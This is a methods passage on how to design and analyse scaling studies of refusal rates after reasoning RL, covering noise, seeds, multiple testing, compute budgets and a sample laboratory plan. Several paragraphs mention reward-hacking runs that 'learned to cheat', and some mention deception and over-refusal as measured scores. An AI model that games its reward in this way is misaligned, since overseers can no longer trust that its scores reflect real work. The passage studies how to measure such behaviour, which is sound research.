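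A trend can also be real even if the measured rates don't rise at every step. Suppose the true refusal rate rises by 1.6 points from each size to the next, for a total of 8 points across six sizes, and a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per size, any two neighboring models will appear in the wrong order 39% of the time, and all six will appear in the right order less than a quarter of the time.

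### Thresholds and U-shapes

A straight line fits poorly if the behavior appears suddenly at some model size, but with one run per size, a sudden jump is weak evidence of a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds on counting and addition problems and tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The probability of learning the general method rose gradually with model size. The same recipe produced a smooth rise or an abrupt jump in performance, depending on which seed the researchers followed from size to size.

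They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on a multiple-choice test. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and continued training, 80 times at each size. The 0.5B runs split into a group near 0%, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B runs all scored around or above 25%. Resetting whole layers adds far more randomness than changing the seed in reasoning RL, so such splits may be rarer in reasoning RL. But Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking runs split in a similar way, and some never learned to cheat.

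Suppose the probability that a run learns to cheat is 5, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% at the six sizes in a ladder. With one run per size, there is a 55% chance of seeing a clean jump, with no cheating below some size and cheating at that size and every larger one. The jump can fall at any of the five gaps between sizes, so another team with new seeds would often report a different threshold. Locating the change properly requires estimating how often runs cheat at each size, which takes many runs. About 7 runs per size can distinguish a probability of 20% from one of 80%, but distinguishing 40% from 60% takes about 95.

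In a U-shaped pattern, the slope can be close to zero even when size has a large effect. If the refusal rates of six models, from smallest to largest, are 80, 74, 70, 70, 74 and 80%, the fitted line changes by only half a point from end to end. A team that expects such a pattern can compare the average of the two end models with the average of the two middle ones. With one run per size, a standard deviation of 4 points and no base-model effect, this difference has a standard error of 4 points and would have to reach about 11 points to be detectable, so even the 10-point dip in this example would often be missed. The comparison is also valid only if the team chose it before looking at the scores, because six noisy points often appear to form some curve.

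Average accuracy can follow a U-shape across model sizes because the share of runs that succeed changes. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size. Fewer runs succeeded at those sizes, but average accuracy among the successful runs did not fall. Plotting each run as a separate point shows the split between successful and failed runs, which an average with an error bar hides.

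### Scores near 0% or 100%

Straight lines also fit poorly when a score nears its maximum. Suppose the true refusal rates at the six sizes are 90, 95, 98, 99, 99.5 and 99.8%. A straight line fitted to them predicts 101% at 32B. It also misrepresents the improvement, because the last two steps add only 0.8 points in total, while the share of harmful requests the model fulfills falls fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%.

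A common solution is to fit the line to the log odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the refusal rate. On this scale the six rates become 2.2, 2.9, 3.9, 4.6, 5.3 and 6.2, which lie close to a straight line. The cost is that noise grows toward the ends of the scale. In a test with 300 requests, a model that refuses 99.8% of the time fulfills fewer than one on average, and more than half of all such tests would show no failures at all. The measured rate is then 100%, whose log odds are infinite. A model of the counts themselves (logistic regression) avoids infinite values at single sizes, but it can't supply the missing information about how rare the failures are. For that, the team needs more prompts or harder ones.

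The detectable changes in the table above also assume the same noise at every size. If the refusal rate rises from 70% to 99% as models get larger, sampling noise in a test with a fixed number of prompts falls to about a fifth, and run-to-run noise probably shrinks too, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The small models then contribute most of the uncertainty in the slope.

### Trying several safety scores

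Every calculation so far assumes that the team tests one score, chosen in advance. But a study might measure refusals on three prompt sets, over-refusal, deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and then discuss whichever score changes with size. The table shows how often noise alone produces a trend in at least one score, assuming independent scores, one run per size, a standard deviation of 4 points and no base-model effect.

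| Safety scores tried | At least one significant trend at the 5% level | At least one fitted change of 8 points or more across the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 66% |
| 20 | 64% | 89% |

A team that measures ten scores unrelated to model size should therefore expect at least one to rise or fall by as much as in the invented ladder. Trying two judges, leaving out the smallest model because it "barely works", or switching between percentages and log odds gives the team more chances to find such a trend, even if the paper mentions only the final choice.

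Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten scores, each trend has to reach p < 0.005. At four degrees of freedom, this raises the change detectable with one run per size from about 18 points to about 35. It is usually better to name one main score, one direction and one judge before training and to treat everything else as a source of ideas for later studies.

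Safety scores from the same models are rarely independent. A cautious model will probably refuse more requests on all three prompt sets and also score higher on over-refusal. Correlated scores are less likely than independent ones to produce at least one false trend, but a false trend in one score tends to appear in others too. Refusal rates that rise with model size on all three prompt sets can therefore reflect the same chance differences among the six models rather than three independent confirmations of a trend.

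Repeating the whole ladder with new training seeds is a stronger check, but not a fully independent one, because the base models stay the same. If base-model effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise per run has a standard deviation of 4, the base models account for 9 / 25, or 36%, of the chance variance, and the second ladder shares that part. If the first ladder showed a 10-point rise purely by luck, the second would show a 3.6-point rise on average.

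## Dividing a fixed budget among sizes, runs and test prompts

If a team has trained every model in its ladder once and can double its compute, a second run at every size would lower the smallest detectable change in refusals from about 23 points to 19. Using the same extra compute to train a second model family would lower it to about 14. These estimates assume, as in the previous section, a spread of 4 points for one run and a base-model effect of 3 points. Testing takes so little compute compared with training that the team should rarely cut back on it.

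### What a run costs

The compute reported for reasoning RL differs by a factor of several thousand. Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3B model for 60 GRPO steps in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their whole study cost $8.69 on one rented Nvidia A100, and reproducing its trained models would take about 5.5 GPU-hours. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports 48 GPU-hours for the first 200 steps of training a 4B model, about two thirds of it spent generating answers. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates 152 GPU-hours on H200s for 900 steps with a 7B model. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates about 20,000 GPU-hours for a 32B run with tool use, which costs $10,000 at $0.50 per GPU-hour. The same run would cost $40,000 at the $2 rate that DeepSeek-AI assumed.

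Run time doesn't always rise in proportion to model size. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, a run on eight H100s took 12.2 hours for a 0.6B model and 38.3 hours for an 8B model, so 13 times the parameters took 3.1 times as long. A 1.5B model took 9.2 hours, less than the 0.6B model. For models this small, answer length and idle hardware may affect run time as much as parameter count does.

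### How many tests each run needs

At one rung, a team trains $R$ runs and tests each $K$ times, where one test means one answer to every prompt. If a run costs $c_{\text{run}}$ and a test $c_{\text{eval}}$, a budget $B$ buys $R = B/(c_{\text{run}} + Kc_{\text{eval}})$ runs. Neither runs nor tests change the base-model effect, so the calculation can leave it out. The remaining variance of the rung's average is

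$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right)\left(c_{\text{run}} + Kc_{\text{eval}}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on $K$. One, $\sigma_t^2 c_{\text{eval}}K$, grows with more tests, and the other, $\sigma_e^2 c_{\text{run}}/K$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

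$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2} \times \frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{eval}}}}$$

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for group therapy trials, with therapy groups in place of runs and patients in place of tests.

For the 7B model in the invented ladder, the estimated variances were 4.2 between training runs and 3.3 for one test of 300 requests. The 152-hour run in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* generated about 460,000 answers, so 300 answers cost about 0.1 GPU-hours even with the training updates included. If a judge model doubles this to 0.2, the best number of tests is

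$$K = \sqrt{\frac{3.3}{4.2} \times \frac{152}{0.2}} \approx 24$$

All 24 tests add about 3% to the compute used by the run. With ten tests per run instead of 24, the team would need 3% more compute for the same precision, but with a single test it would need 68% more.

The team can also spread its answers over more prompts. Sampling one answer to each of 3,000 prompts gives the same sampling noise as sampling ten answers to each of 300, with less error from the choice of prompts. The supply of independent, well-written prompts usually limits how far the team can take this. Very small prompt sets can make repeated training runs almost useless. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes two training runs of one configuration whose refusal rates after an attack differed by 20 points, but this was a difference of only two answers on a ten-prompt test. The paper estimates that distinguishing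 a 50% refusal rate from a 40% one would take several hundred prompts per condition.

### How many runs each size needs

The slope of a ladder depends most on its smallest and largest models, and small models are cheap to train. If $d_s$ is the distance of a rung's log size from the mean, the variance of the fitted slope is proportional to the sum of $d_s^2\sigma^2/R_s$. One more run at a rung lowers this sum by roughly $d_s^2\sigma^2/R_s^2$ and costs $c_s$. The budget goes furthest when the last GPU-hour buys the same reduction at every rung, so $d_s^2/(R_s^2c_s)$ has to be equal everywhere. This gives

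$$R_s \propto \frac{|d_s|}{\sqrt{c_s}}$$

The table applies the rule to the invented ladder, first assuming that GPU time is proportional to model size, and then using the H100 timings, where it grows more slowly, roughly as size to the power 0.44.

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean log size | 3.13 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 2.87 |
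| Runs for each 32B run, cost proportional to size | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Runs for each 32B run, cost growing more slowly | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

If compute per run is proportional to model size, the smallest model gets about nine runs for each run of the largest. If there were no base-model effect, this division would match the precision of equal numbers of runs with 62% of the compute. The ratio drops to about three if compute per run grows as slowly with size as in the timings, which only cover models up to 8B. A team should therefore time a short run at each size before applying the rule.

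The ratio also changes if some sizes vary more between runs than others. The number of runs should then be proportional to $|d_s|\sigma_s/\sqrt{c_s}$, so if the 32B model's spread were twice that of the 0.5B model, the ratio of nine would fall to between four and five. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* applies the same square-root rule to variation between clusters, such as clinics, in the two arms of a medical trial. The spreads are usually unknown at the planning stage, so Candel and van Breukelen recommend listing the plausible values and choosing the design with the best worst-case performance across them.

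An equal division is often good enough. Moerbeek (2025), in *Optimal group sizes for testing group mean differences using the Bayes factor*, varied the cost of one of three groups from half to four times that of the others. Equal group sizes weakened the evidence for the correct group ordering, measured by the Bayes factor, by at most 14.4%.

A curved trend is a more serious problem, because the rule gives the fewest runs to the middle sizes, where a bend would show. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and found that 52.8% of answers were unsafe at 0.6B, 40.8% at 1.7B, 18.9% at 4B and 20.0% at 8B. A straight line would miss the flattening after 4B, although the flattening may not come from size alone, because the group ran the two larger models in a compressed 4-bit format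 and the two smaller ones in 16 bits. To test for a bend in the invented ladder by comparing the end sizes with the 3B and 7B models, a team would need about twice as many runs at 7B as at 32B, but the rule for the slope gives 7B half as many as 32B.

The base-model effect removes most of the benefit of the rule's allocation, though it leaves the proportions unchanged. If the effect is 3 points and the run spread is 4, a second run of the 0.5B model lowers the standard error of its average from 5.0 to 4.1 points, but a ninth lowers it only from 3.32 to 3.28. With enough compute for three runs at every size, the rule would assign 26 runs to the 0.5B model and lower the detectable change across the ladder only from 13 points to 12.

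### A run, a size or a second family

The table compares three ways to extend a ladder with one run at each of six model sizes. For each, it gives the smallest change from 0.5B to 32B that the team could detect with 80% power, using the same assumed spreads and assuming cost is proportional to model size.

| Purchase | Added compute | Noise known (points) | Noise estimated from the scores (points) |
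|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1 | 22.8 |
| A second run at every size | 100% | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| One run of a 72B model | 124% | 13.6 | 17.0 |
| A second family at the same six sizes | 100% | 12.1 | 13.6 |

The second family helps most because each of its models adds a new base-model effect as well as a new training run. It also gives the team more scores for estimating the noise. A 72B model helps by widening the range of sizes. Adding a 4B model would leave the slope almost as uncertain, since 4B is close to the middle of the range. However, it would use little of the budget and could help reveal a bend in the trend.

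The figures for the second family assume that size has the same effect in both families, though their overall levels may differ. Tan and colleagues found a difference in level in mathematics, where Llama 3 models followed the same form of curve as Qwen2.5 but reached about 50% at 70B, compared with about 59% for Qwen2.5 at 72B. If refusals rise with size in one family but not the other, the average of the two slopes would be a poor predictor of the slope in a third family.

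### Cheap substitutes for repeated runs

Teams that can't afford repeated training often report some other kind of variation. None of the five common substitutes measures the base-model effect.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several checkpoints of one run | Fluctuation within that run, plus evaluation noise | How far another seed would have led |
| Repeated tests of one model | Sampling noise | All training-run variance |
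| Bootstrapping over prompts | Error from the choice of prompts, plus sampling noise | All training-run variance |
| The spread at small sizes, applied to large ones | Training-run variance at the small sizes | Any change in that variance with size |
| Short or low-rank runs | Training-run variance of a cheaper recipe | Differences that depend on the full recipe |

Checkpoints from one run share the same early randomness, so their scores can be close to each other but far from those of another seed. Having several checkpoints also makes it tempting to report the best one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports the best of 18 to 31 checkpoints and warns that this inflates every score. If the checkpoints' errors were independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 4 points too high.

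*SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, did not have the budget to retrain every model. It instead sampled answers to 50 prompts five times from fixed trained models and acknowledges that this does not replace retraining.

Bootstrapping over test prompts can give a narrow interval around the result of a single run. Sagtani and Garg found that RL after supervised training added 0.33 points on unfamiliar tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. They used one training seed and computed the interval by resampling the tasks, so it leaves out variation between seeds. Including even a training-run standard deviation of 0.2 points would extend it below zero. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports both kinds of variation. It compared training a selected part of a model with training random parts of equal width, using a bootstrap over 159 harmful prompts and four training seeds per condition. On Llama,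 the worst of the four selected-part runs (8.8% successful attacks) did better than the best of 18 random-part runs (11.3%). Those two runs differ by only four prompts, but complete separation of 4 runs from 18 would be very unlikely by chance.

Applying a spread measured at one model size to another size is a guess. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call their 4.4-point figure an assumption when they use it for other models or recipes. Even for the model they measured, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The figure comes from low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, so it may not apply to recipes that train the whole model.

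Short runs can exaggerate differences that later disappear. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), scores on a programming test after one pass through the data ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 across training setups, mainly because some had learned the answer format sooner. By the fifth pass, most setups had similar programming scores. Short runs could also understate the spread in refusals if it builds up slowly.

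### The dispute over replication

Some researchers consider one to three runs per configuration enough for a scaling study. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) argues that repeating every configuration would multiply the compute without changing the qualitative conclusions. It checked this by running Llama 3 with three seeds on mathematics and summarization and found generally stable curves, but it used preference training, not reasoning RL.

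Successful forecasts are better evidence that results are stable across runs. Tan and colleagues predicted the learning efficiency of a 72B model from models of 32B and below. Large differences between runs would probably have made that prediction inaccurate. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its first half, but both halves share one seed, so this is weaker evidence about replication. Some safety results are stable too. *HARC* (2026), which trains models directly to resist harmful requests, repeated its method with three seeds. Its conclusions held, and Llama's results under attack varied little, but the comparison methods had one seed each.

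The opposing argument is that most of this evidence concerns scores that the training rewards, or averages over many tests. A smooth curve on the rewarded task is weak evidence about other behavior. Khatri and colleagues found that small-batch runs stopped improving on other mathematics tests while their scores on held-out training problems kept rising, and they leave a full study of generalization to others.

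*Why2Speak* (2026) used RL with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly the trained models' behavior depended on their reasoning. Three seeds with the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The effect was statistically significant within every run, but its sign changed between seeds. Three seeds with the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The smaller spread is consistent with the idea that a reward stabilizes the behavior it rewards, but three runs per reward are too few to establish a difference in spread.

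A group that still has the models from its repeated runs could largely settle the dispute without training anything. It would give every model the same harmful requests, sample at least ten answers to each, subtract the evaluation noise, and compare the spread in refusals with the spread in mathematics scores. Three runs at each of seven sizes would be enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 1 point from one of 4. If it were near 1 point, repeated runs would add almost nothing, given a base-model effect of 3 points, but if it were near 4, one run per size would leave a lot of avoidable noise.

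Even if refusals vary widely between seeds, one run on each of many base models is a more compute-efficient way to detect a trend than many runs on a few. Repeated runs are still necessary to measure training noise and to find out how often a recipe fails.

### A design for a modest laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has one machine with eight H100s for about four weeks, or a little over 5,000 GPU-hours. It could train 12 released chat models from three families, twice each, with the same RL recipe. Chat models are a better starting point than purely pretrained ones because they already refuse many harmful requests. The GPU-hours below are rounded from the published H100 timings, and the 14B figure assumes that GPU-hours are proportional to model size above 8B.

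| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6B | – | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 1.5B | 1.7B | 1B | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| 3B | 4B | 3B | 175 | 6 | 1,050 |
| 7B | 8B | 8B | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 14B | – | – | 525 | 2 | 1,050 |

The 24 runs take 4,900 GPU-hours. The laboratory then tests each trained model, and each of the 12 starting models, on 600 independent harmful requests, with ten answers per request. Using the generation time estimated above for a 7B model, this takes about 2 GPU-hours per model, or perhaps 4 with a judge, for a total of about 150 GPU-hours across all 36 models with the judge included. If the average refusal rate is 80%, sampling noise is under half a percentage point. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the judge's labels at each model size.

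Before the main runs, the laboratory writes down the analysis:

- The main score is the refusal rate after RL, measured at the final checkpoint in the same number format at every size.
- The two runs of each model are averaged, and a line with one shared slope and a separate level for each family is fitted to the 12 averages.
- The slope counts as significant if it is more than 2.31 standard errors from zero, the 5% threshold with eight degrees of freedom.
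- Collapsed runs are counted and reported, not replaced with new seeds.
- A bend, the change from before RL and the slope without the 14B model are secondary results.

Sagtani and Garg also fixed the wording of their conclusions in advance. They would describe a null result as no detectable gain at the scale they tested, and they reserved strong language for effects of at least 5 points. When a pilot led them to change their question, they amended the plan in writing before the main runs.

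The paper should list every run's score and state the number of base models, training seeds and answers per prompt separately. Verma advises reporting the number of seeds and a confidence interval with every claimed gain. A few seeds can still support a simple ranking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, one of three methods came last with all three seeds. If the methods were equally good, a method chosen in advance would come last all three times with a probability of 1 in 27. However, three seeds are too few to estimate the size of the difference well.

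With a run spread of 4 points and a base-model effect of 3, this design could detect a slope of about 2.6 points per doubling, or 12 points from 0.5B to 14B. Running each model only once would halve the training compute, but the smallest detectable change would rise to 15 points and the laboratory could not measure its training noise. If both values were half as large, the two-run design could detect a change of about 6 points. The invented ladder rises 8 points over six doublings, or 1.3 points per doubling, and at the original spreads this design would find that trend significant less than a third of the time. The 95% interval for the change from 0.5B to 14B would extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would still be compatible with a substantial effect of size.
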